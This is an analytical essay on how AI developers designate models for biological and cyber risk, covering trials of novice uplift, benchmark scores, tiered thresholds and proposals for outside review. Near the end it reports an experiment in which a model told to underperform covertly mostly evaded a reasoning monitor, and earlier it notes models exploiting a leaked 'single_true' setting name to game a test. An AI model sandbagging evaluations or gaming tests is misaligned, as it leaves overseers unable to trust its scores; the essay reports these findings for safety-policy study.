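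Refusal rates vary widely among models with the same designation. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refused 1.8% of the questions on the tacit knowledge test, according to Infobae, while GPT-6 Astra refused nearly 30%. OpenAI relies more on controlling access to the Rosalind models. For GPT-Rosalind-6, it approves each organisation, which must limit access to authorised users and have qualified people review the model's results before those results influence experiments.

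Safeguards can also change while the designation stays the same. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with its external classifiers off, rarely refused requests in one biosecurity test. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. Changes can also happen after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests of models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts, ranging from benign to highly dangerous. Most results barely changed between 6 October and 5 November 2026, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

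### The scores behind a yes or no

A yes-or-no designation leaves out most of the evidence behind it. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers eight biological tests, but the resulting designation is just "High".

Medical researchers often warn against turning measurements into two categories. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* accepts that doctors need categories to make decisions, but says that categorizing measurements discards information, and that the loss is greatest when there are only two categories. A developer likewise needs categories to decide whether to apply a set of safeguards, but readers who only want to understand a model would be better off with the scores.

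Benish calculates how much information is lost when a test score is reduced to a positive or negative result. The example is a hypothetical disease that affects 20% of patients, where sick people score one standard deviation higher on a test than healthy people. The exact score provides 0.106 bits of information on average. A positive or negative result provides 0.071 bits with the best possible cut-off, about a third less. If the cut-off were so low that 90% of patients tested positive, the result would provide only about 0.02 bits, roughly four-fifths less than the exact score. A designation threshold that most new models pass loses information in the same way.

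A designation doesn't show how far a model is from the threshold. GPT-6 Luna passed the indicative threshold on TroubleshootingBench by about 2 points and Astra passed it by 12, but both are designated High. Designations can also make models close to the threshold look more different than they are. *Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer* describes the same problem for patients on either side of a cut-off, whom doctors may place in very different risk groups. Similarly, SecureBio found OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 broadly alike in biological ability, but only GPT-5 has a designation.

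The designation also hides the developer's uncertainty. A company that thinks its model has a 10% chance of meeting the threshold and one that thinks the chance is 95% might both treat their models as High. Readers also can't tell from the designation when the evidence changes. According to Infobae, OpenAI lowered one of Astra's published SecureBio scores from 61.6% to 59.2% on 30 October 2026, because the original test had allowed web search and the tests of the comparison models had not. The correction matters to anyone comparing those models, but Astra is High with either score.

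Readers can recover much of this by looking up the published scores, although similar tests provide less information together than the sum of what each provides alone. Benish gives the example of two tests for blood clots. A clinical checklist provides 0.111 bits of information and a blood test 0.125, but together they provide 0.197, less than the sum of 0.236, because they partly repeat each other. Tests of laboratory knowledge probably overlap in the same way, so a developer whose model passes three of them has less evidence than three independent findings would provide.

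## Does outside evidence show that designated models are more dangerous?

The tests behind a designation mostly measure a model's knowledge, but the thresholds concern what people can do with its help. To validate the designations, researchers would have to show that designated models give novices more real-world uplift than undesignated ones. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, so the available evidence comes from trials and tests designed for other purposes.

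A direct study would randomly assign beginners to use the internet alone, the internet and a designated model, or the internet and an undesignated model. Both models would have their safeguards off, and they should be about the same age because newer models tend to be better at everything. GPT-6 Astra would probably outperform a chatbot from 2024 even if its designation gave us no information beyond its release date.

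The study would also have to be large. Suppose 6% of people with the undesignated model finish the work and 12% of those with the designated one do. Researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The largest laboratory trial so far had 153 people in total.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran that trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks, they spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together used low-risk materials to model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but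 no protocols or technical help, and they had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The study randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that had no safety classifiers. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use such models. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

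The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
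| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group could use both designated and undesignated models. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 models were available from the start. GPT-5 was added for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. People could switch between models or use several at once, so we can't tell from the results whether the designated ones helped more. Hong and colleagues recorded how much people used each model, but participants chose for themselves, and those who preferred Opus 4 may have differed from the rest in other ways.

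This is almost certainly the outside trial that Google considered when it cleared Gemini 3 Pro. Google attributes its trial to Panoplia Laboratories, and METR (2026), in a post that one of the trial's authors wrote for that AI-testing organisation, gives Panoplia as Active Site's former name. The details match too. Both descriptions involve novices, an internet-only control group, Gemini 2.5 models and money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. (The Forum had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over the design.)

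Google listed the trial among several sources that did not show Gemini 3 Pro giving attackers dangerous uplift. That is accurate, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real uplift.

### What the trial can rule out

The tasks were much harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI, and experts and forecasters surveyed separately had predicted 12% and 27%. The trial had only nine successes, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* warns that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%.

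The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The true effect of AI probably lies between lowering the success rate by 10 percentage points and raising it by 7. The trial is therefore good evidence against the gain of roughly 22 points that the researchers had planned for, but not against a doubling from about 6% to about 12%. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have a 36% chance of detecting it, and that it would fail to detect a tripling about a quarter of the time.

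The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once, allowing for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. Its best estimate is that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 10 novices in 100 would complete a task with the internet, about 14 would with AI, but the true number could be as low as 7 or as high as 26. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason for some caution, though the alternative models they tried gave broadly similar overall estimates.

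Other results also suggest a small benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Participants who reached an early step but never finished might have done so with more time.

None of the companies' definitions gives a figure, so it is unclear whether an uplift of 1.42 would meet any of their thresholds. For its planning trial with Opus 4, Anthropic had judged a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable, and 2.62 is just below that. But Anthropic's ratio compared scores for written plans rather than success in the laboratory, and nobody has shown that the same ratio indicates the same danger in both. Even a much larger trial could therefore fail to settle whether a model had met a threshold.

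The results still surprised many people who follow the subject. Before they came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after the results came out. That seems about right, because the results should lower the estimate of someone who expected a huge effect but are compatible with a modest one.

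### Newer trials

No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published, which leaves a gap of more than a year in the evidence. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and cost $1.9 million. By METR's count, companies launched four frontier models while the trial was under way.

The other published laboratory evidence on novices comes from a pilot that Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten people with no laboratory experience attempted a common but complex biology task, using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI system. There was some sign that the AI system helped, but ten people are far too few to estimate how much.

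Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, describes a test in which biologists with PhD-level training wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, although graders considered none of the plans fully viable. This is evidence that recent models help trained people plan. It provides little evidence about novices doing laboratory work, and no published trial seems to have measured AI's effect on trained biologists' laboratory work.

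### Why good scores did not become good experiments

METR notes that o3, one of the models in the Active Site trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. OpenAI had not designated o3, although developers use this test to decide on designations.

Novices can also get high scores with AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices similar models and up to 13 hours to work on computer-based problems. Across eight sets of questions, novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline.

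The 4.2 uplift in accuracy and the 1.4 uplift in laboratory success measure different things on different tasks. But their intervals barely touch, so it would be a mistake to treat the first as an estimate of the second.

The most popular explanation is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, and the trial offers some support for this. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if people needed to watch someone handle cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

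*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), published in November 2026, complicates that explanation. It describes a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. Before starting the lab work for this task, participants must choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method for joining them. A model with the right information should be able to make these choices, since they involve no manual skill.

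The notebooks show that many people in the AI group requested the correct pieces of DNA along with others, and then used the wrong ones. Of the 60 who requested materials, 56 had asked for the right ones, but only 12 finished the task. Rodriguez and colleagues counted 27 who used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four who used the wrong method. That leaves 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was up to 41%. The original data had suggested a rate of 21%, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle, because everyone who requested the right materials seemed to have chosen correctly.

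This matters for forecasts about newer models. If better advice had led all 60 people to choose the right path, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. The real figure would probably have been lower, because people who chose correctly in 2025 may also have been more careful in the lab. The calculation also covers only one of the three tasks, so it can't be applied to the whole process.

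Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. They conclude that a future trial could find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable but not certain, because a novice still has to recognise good advice, follow it and avoid spoiling the experiment in some other way.

There is also evidence that AI can help people who aren't beginners with cloning. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5's changes made a molecular cloning protocol 79 times as efficient. But the experiment did not test novices, so it is little evidence that GPT-5 meets the High threshold.

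### Designated and undesignated models on the same tests

Outside tests of several developers' models are a cheaper alternative to trials. They could show whether designated models are more capable in biology, but they can't show uplift.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) compared five recent models on 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. It is unrelated to LAB-Bench, a test that Google uses. Each model saw the evidence that scientists had at the time and had to choose the next step. The researchers then checked each answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.

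| Model | Criteria passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.8% | 34–48% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.5% | 33–49% |
| Grok 4.7 | 29.6% | 23–37% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 28.2% | 23–34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.4% | 13–24% |

The two top-scoring models, Astra and Opus 5.5, both have biological-risk designations. It is less clear whether the other three do, but xAI, Meta and Google did not designate their earlier models, Grok 4.1, Llama 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the three newer models are also undesignated, the scores are consistent with the designations.

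Still, the comparison is only weak support for them. It covers five models and 20 tasks, with one attempt per task, and the intervals for Astra and Grok 4.7 overlap. Each model ran in its own developer's software, which may have affected the scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's faster, cheaper line, so its low score is little evidence of how Google's best model would do. Most importantly, choosing the next experiment in a drug-discovery programme is a professional skill, and the two leading models may simply be better at difficult work in general.

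Comparisons with open-weight models would be more useful, because anyone can remove those models' safeguards. No single outside test of biological ability seems to include both the designated models of late 2026 and the strongest open-weight ones. SecureBio's BioTIER tests measure which prompts models will answer, not how good the answers are. The missing information matters more for open-weight models because, as METR points out, a developer can tighten a closed model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

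Two broader assessments are consistent with strong scores across the frontier, but they don't separate designated models from the rest. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that models had overtaken PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments, and that models with search and coding tools were increasingly able to design workable protocols. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, also cites models that beat experts at virology and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues cite the same review to note that researchers have barely studied whether models with such scores make people better at physical laboratory work.

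### Two models with one designation

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are useful to compare because OpenAI treats both as High and SecureBio tested both. The table uses the results OpenAI published in the Astra system card, with OpenAI's later correction to the WCB score.

| SecureBio test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 65.9% | 66.5% |
| WCB, another set of questions | 59.2% | 67.6% |
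| Reproducing published biological AI models | 83% of published performance | 69% |
| Evading safety screening | 0.728 | 0.726 |

Astra was clearly better at reproducing other researchers' AI models, which requires working independently on a computer for a long time. It was also the first model SecureBio had seen complete a protein design task within the limits on time and computing power. It set records on two versions of the Virology Capabilities Test. Sol scored about 8 points higher on WCB, and the models scored almost the same on the other two tests.

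Whether the newer model is more dangerous depends on what kind of help an attacker wants. Sol might be at least as helpful as Astra to someone who wants facts explained. Astra looks more worrying if an attacker could hand over a whole computational project. Both models have the same designation, so it doesn't show this difference.

Some of the gaps may come from how SecureBio scores the tests. For the question sets, it leaves out the questions that a model refuses and calculates accuracy on the rest. Refusing mainly hard questions therefore raises a model's score, and refusing mainly easy ones lowers it. For example, a model that knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions scores 60% if it answers them all, but 75% if it refuses 20 that it would have got wrong. Astra refuses more often than earlier OpenAI models on some biology tests, so small differences in this table deserve little weight.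 The result on reproducing AI models doesn't have this problem, because SecureBio used a version of Astra that rarely refuses, but it is based on only six tasks.

The screening-evasion test comes closest to actual misuse. One of Astra's answers was the first to receive full marks from SecureBio on both criteria, but SecureBio's experts still doubted that the approach would be efficient or reliable in practice.

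### Do tests overstate the danger, or do trials understate it?

One of two common interpretations of the gap between scores and laboratory results is that tests overstate what a novice can do with a model, because novices can't ask questions or judge answers as well as the experts who write the tests. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI did worse than the models did alone, so novices failed to use some of the models' ability even when no laboratory work was involved.

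Trained scientists seem to have a similar problem. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. OpenAI has also acknowledged that the usual tests, built around charts and images chosen for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data.

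This interpretation is better supported for the models of 2025, and it is a strong reason not to treat scores alone as confirming a designation. Those models may still have given some uplift, which is the best estimate from the Active Site trial.

Alternatively, trials may underestimate what a determined person could do. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped a model to diagnose it. Participants could not study between sessions and had eight weeks, while Anthropic's definition allows an attacker up to a year. METR adds that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes one such tool, a headset with a camera that films the wearer's hands and warns of mistakes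 before they happen. If it works as well as its makers hope, it would help with the skills that are hard to explain in text.

But some features of the trial made the work easier than in a real attack. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA assembly and let people attempt the tasks separately instead of as one continuous process. The effect on the estimate of uplift is unclear. AI might help a lot with finding equipment and suppliers, in which case the trial missed part of the benefit, or the difficulty of finding them might stop nearly everyone, with or without AI.

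For the models of 2026, the second interpretation is quite plausible. The reanalysis identified specific mistakes that held people back, and newer models apparently make fewer of them. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. This justifies keeping precautionary safeguards until someone runs a newer trial, at least where the safeguards impose little burden. But nobody has measured the uplift that the threshold describes, so there isn't enough evidence to say that a particular model "meets" it.

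Neither interpretation helps much with the choice between models. If tests overstate the danger, they probably do so for both designated and undesignated models. Better tools or more patient users could also get more out of both. A new trial could show that AI triples novices' success without validating the designations, if participants could again choose freely from every leading model.

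## Can higher tiers or better rules make designations informative again?

When almost every new model gets the same label, a natural fix is to add a stricter label above it. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a second biological tier, but neither appears to have put a model in it yet. The higher tiers will help only if the companies apply them to some models and not others, for reasons outsiders can follow.

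### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* took effect on 8 July 2026. The September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines the two biological thresholds Anthropic now uses. CB-1 applies to models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and deploy them. CB-2 covers new weapons and applies to models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier. With such a model, a well-resourced team could go from design to deployment without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

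Anthropic treats its recent large models, including Claude Opus 5.5, as CB-1 but not CB-2. The hardest case was a model it released in June 2026 in two forms. Claude Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 is for vetted users. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 just below the CB-2 border. It also thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team working on a new biological weapon and "materially increase their chances of success".

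These two statements are compatible because a model can help a team a lot without replacing a specialist. Suppose a team has a 2% chance of success alone, 6% with the model and 20% with a world-leading specialist. The model triples the team's chances, but the team would still badly want the specialist, so the model is below CB-2.

Anthropic's strongest piece of evidence for CB-2 was a harmless planning exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

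But six teams is a very small sample. If specialists and generalists were equally good, the generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance, and a modest specialist advantage could easily have gone undetected. All six teams also had the model, so the exercise can't show how far behind the generalists would have been without it. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead, although the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Mythos 5.1 was modestly more capable overall than the model in the first exercise, so the reversal is probably due to chance.

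Anthropic found evidence against applying CB-2 to Mythos 5. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, tended to accept whatever approach the user suggested, and sometimes carried out plans even after identifying flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic couldn't test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. Anthropic's conclusion that the model falls short of CB-2 seems defensible under the current wording.

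But Anthropic (2026) had revised the threshold's wording on 26 May, about two weeks before it released Mythos 5. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi describes the earlier version as covering models that could significantly help attackers in general, and calls the new one strictly harder to reach. A model that materially increases an expert team's chances would very probably have met the earlier version. thezvi also objects that the new version treats the shortage of top specialists as the only obstacle that matters, when a model might help attackers just as much by removing other obstacles.

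Anthropic had a reason to narrow the definition of CB-2. In April it had acknowledged that many models already met the old wording if read literally, so the designation would have been inflated from the start. The narrower definition is more useful for telling models apart, but it is also part of the reason no model is in the tier.

Anthropic also uses a different burden of proof for each tier. It says it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". For CB-2, it was uncertain but concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. The precautionary rule it applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 would have given a model near the border a designation. CB-2 has stayed rare because Anthropic doesn't apply that rule to it.

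Anthropic did change the safeguards, adding classifiers to Fable 5 that restrict advanced biology research and later applying the same ones to Fable 5.1. It says it did not apply these expanded safeguards to weaker models, including Claude Opus 5. In practice, it therefore has an unnamed level between ordinary CB-1 and CB-2. A name for that level would be more informative than either existing label because it would separate models that Anthropic already treats differently.

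### OpenAI's tests for Critical

OpenAI's upper tier, Critical, covers models that can help experts and models that can do the whole job alone. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra four tests of biological prediction, three of them new.

Two of the tests involve materials that are harmless in themselves:

- **Viral-capsid packaging.** Gene therapists use a harmless virus, AAV, to carry DNA into cells. The model sees laboratory results for 5,000 variants of the virus's protein shell, or capsid, and predicts how well another 1,100 will assemble. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts every variant in the right order and about 0 if it guesses. Astra scored 0.528, against an indicative threshold of 0.600.
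- **Protein function.** The model sees how about half of 411 small changes affect a well-studied human protein and predicts the effects of the rest. The score is the share of the variation in the results that its predictions account for. Astra scored 0.40, against an indicative threshold of 0.60.

Astra also missed the thresholds on the other two tests, which concern how viruses interact with their hosts. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical.

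OpenAI set the packaging threshold with guidance from internal and external experts, and the protein threshold after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It describes its approach to both as preliminary and says the protein threshold was difficult to choose. It gives the number of experts surveyed but not the spread of their answers. If nearly all of them chose something close to 0.60, Astra is well short, but if half chose 0.40 and half chose 0.80, half would say that Astra had already reached the level.

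The tests themselves are an improvement. The three new ones use unpublished experimental results, so a model can't simply recall the answers. OpenAI is retiring two older tests, partly because of flaws it found while running them. In one, the model had to pick out which proteins in each set of five bind to a target. Some interim versions of the model inferred that exactly one protein in each set did, because a software setting had "single_true" in its name. In the other, OpenAI graded DNA designs against another AI system's predictions, so a model could score well by copying that system's mistakes.

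### Would the higher tier fill up too?

The higher tier could stop distinguishing models in the same way the lower one did. Once a model passed the tests for the higher tier, OpenAI would probably say again that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

The scores give a mixed picture of how soon that might happen. A simple, freely available protein model scores 0.288 on the packaging test, and Astra has covered about 77% of the distance from there to the threshold. But GPT-5.6 Sol, released about ten weeks earlier, scored 0.529, so Astra showed no progress over it. On the protein test, Sol scored 0.30 and Astra 0.40, and two more gains of that size would reach 0.60. Two models are far too few to show a trend, but the protein threshold doesn't look safely out of reach.

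A Critical designation, however, would disrupt OpenAI much more than a High one, because the company would have to halt development and could not just reuse its existing safeguards. This should discourage needless designations, but it could also discourage necessary ones. A company facing such a designation has a strong reason to emphasize its model's weaknesses, raise a preliminary threshold or replace a test that the model has passed. Any of these choices might be justified, but outsiders would find it hard to tell. Upper-tier designations might therefore stay rare either because few models are that dangerous or because companies are reluctant to make them.

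### Why the cyber designation was settled in 25 days

OpenAI did use its upper tier for cyber capability, Critical, and the designation distinguished Astra from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had assessed at High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

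A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Testers can try much of this directly. In a laboratory, OpenAI had Astra attack widely used software, including a browser and the core of an operating system. Experts supervised but could not offer ideas. Astra broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that their copy lacked some of the public version's defences. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took no more than 12 hours.

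This was quick partly because the testers could attack a copy of the real target without hurting anyone and could see whether an attack had worked. They could also correct a fault in the experiment and get a new answer within a day. The threshold describes what the model can do alone, so OpenAI didn't have to recruit novices or compare them with a control group. And one convincing success can show that a model has an ability. OpenAI might have needed far longer to clear Astra, because even many failures may only show that the testers didn't try hard enough.

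OpenAI also had a reason to hurry, because it had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and delayed parts of the model's development and release. An unresolved High designation in biology causes no such disruption once the safeguards exist. Anthropic acknowledges that where its safeguards are already in place, it may go into less detail on whether a model has crossed the threshold.

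The cyber finding still needed some judgement. The definition requires "many" systems, and OpenAI describes successful attacks on only a browser and an operating system. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, including some that involved unknown flaws in real products, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra was clearly a large improvement on Sol, and outsiders could measure the difference, but it is less certain whether Astra belonged just above or just below the Critical line.

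Only part of this is possible in biology. Researchers have to use harmless substitutes for a weapon and argue about how much the results apply to real weapons. The High threshold is about help for novices, so testing it directly takes a slow trial like Active Site's.

The part of OpenAI's Critical definition most like the cyber threshold is the one about a model completing the engineering cycle by itself. Testers could give a model access to an automated laboratory, ask it to make something harmless, and check whether it did. Success could come within weeks and would be strong evidence of general laboratory ability. It would be much weaker evidence about the other part of the definition, where an expert uses the model to invent a new threat.

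### Deadlines for precautionary designations

A developer could promise to settle each precautionary designation by a fixed date. Google withdrew Deep Think's alert in under four months, so a deadline of that length is possible when the developer relies on expert analysis. A laboratory trial may take longer. OpenAI's last three flagship releases, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, came ten or eleven weeks apart. At that pace, if a trial takes a year, about five newer flagships will appear before it ends.

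The main objection is that a deadline doesn't produce evidence. If the designation lapsed on that date, a model would lose it even though no one had learned that the model was harmless. If the designation automatically became confirmed, developers would be claiming knowledge they didn't have. It would be better to require a public decision on that date that the model meets the threshold, that it doesn't, or that the developer needs more time. A developer that needs more time should explain why, estimate the chance that the model meets the threshold, and say what result would change its mind.

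The United States tried something similar with terrorism warnings. In 2002 it introduced a scale of five colours, and the national level never fell to either of the two lowest colours. Officials always had more reason to stay cautious than to announce that the danger had passed. In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced the colours with alerts that have an end date, which it can extend if the threat continues. From December 2015 the department also issued bulletins about general threats, and for the next few years it usually replaced each expiring bulletin with a new one.

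An end date makes officials decide whether to renew a warning, but it doesn't stop them from renewing it every time. The comparison with terrorism warnings is also limited. A terrorist plot may end, but a model can do the same things after its designation expires, so an expiry date is reasonable only for a designation based on the developer's uncertainty.

Developers could make faster progress by choosing one model for a full trial and comparing later models with it. If the trial found a large uplift, a later model that was at least as capable would probably provide one too, so the developer could confirm both designations. If the trial found no large uplift, the developer could rule it out only for that model and perhaps weaker ones. That would still be a better starting point than developers have now, when they assess each new model without knowing whether the last one provided a large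 uplift.

Anthropic has tried another approach outside biology. In February 2026 it said it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it would like. It had already promised to publish a report on sabotage risks for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Readers then get the analysis even if the company never settles the designation. The same rule would work for biology if the developer published enough for an outsider to dispute its analysis.

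### Published scores on shared tests

Two companies can use the same test and still set different thresholds. The Virology Capabilities Test and a capsid-packaging test from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics are the closest thing OpenAI and Anthropic have to shared biological tests.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Virology test: level that counts | 31%, about the 80th percentile of experts | 22.1%, the expert average |
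| Virology test: score | GPT-6 Astra: 55.8%, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct | Claude Mythos 5.1: 58% |
| Capsid test: level that counts | A rank correlation of 0.600 | Better than a simple use of a free protein model |
| Capsid test: result | Astra below the level | Mythos 5.1 above the level |

The virology scores are useful because a reader can ignore both companies' levels and see that the two models are about equally good. The capsid results are harder to use. Astra's "below" and Mythos 5.1's "above" do not mean that Mythos 5.1 is better, because OpenAI gives the model thousands of labelled examples while Anthropic gives it none, and the companies score the predictions differently. Their levels are also very far apart. According to Anthropic, every Claude model it tested from Sonnet 4.6 onward beats the free protein model. On OpenAI's version, the free model scores 0.288, so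 Astra would comfortably pass if OpenAI set its level there.

When a company changes its criteria, published scores also let readers judge the results without accepting either the old standard or the new one. In June, Anthropic said that a separate DNA-screening test would raise high concern if a model defeated every screening method for at least one pathogen. In September, the model had to do so for all ten pathogens. The change may only correct the earlier wording, and Anthropic plans to retire the test because it doubts that the results are very informative about real biology.

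The main objection is that scores look more comparable than they are. Astra has at least three scores on the virology test. Two are from OpenAI, and another, 57.8%, is from SecureBio, which tested a pre-release version and left out the questions the model refused to answer. Mythos 5.1's 58% is above the lowest of these, roughly equal to the middle one and below the highest. Small changes in software can also reverse the order of two models. Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 56% on Anthropic's old version of the test, but Opus 5 scored 55% and Mythos 5 59% on the updated version.

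Developers could solve much of this by agreeing on one version of each test, running it on models that don't refuse, and having one organisation score all the results. They should also publish the margin of error. A developer that reports "three points above the level, plus or minus five" tells readers much more about its evidence than one that reports only a pass.

A model might deliberately do badly, which is a harder problem. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the affected questions, compared with nearly all of them for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert underperformance. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment isn't evidence that its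 published scores are too low, but it does make low scores a weaker basis for clearing future models.

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, shows the limits of a more detailed warning. Businesses must warn people before exposing them to any of roughly 900 listed chemicals, unless they can prove the exposure is low enough. A missing warning can cost up to $2,500 a day for each violation, while a needless one costs almost nothing, so many businesses put up a sign to be safe. Since 2018 the standard full-length warning has had to name at least one chemical. This gives shoppers more information, but not the size of the exposure, and businesses still have the same reason to warn too often. Published scores would be more informative because they show how far a model is from the level, but they wouldn't reduce the number of designations unless the consequences of a needless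 one also changed.

### Decisions by an outside body

Developers currently decide the designations themselves, OpenAI through its leadership and Anthropic through its Responsible Scaling Officer. Outside testers such as SecureBio and Irregular supply evidence, but the developers interpret it.

Anthropic has moved slightly towards outside control. The company says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, has been able to request external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. An external reviewer can criticise Anthropic's reasoning in public, which is valuable, but cannot designate a model.

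An independent body with authority over designations would fix problems that deadlines and scores do not. It could apply one definition to every developer, including those that now make no statement, so that the lack of a designation would be informative. Developers would also no longer define the thresholds for models they sell. If such a body had changed CB-2 two weeks before Mythos 5 came out, readers would have had less reason to question the timing.

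However, outsiders usually have less time and access than the developer. The UK AI Security Institute examined whether Astra could evade monitoring, but OpenAI reports that the institute could not finish its tests of the model acting as an agent. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning that the institute expected were missing. A body with legal powers could demand more, but it would still need staff who could judge a new model in the few weeks before its release.

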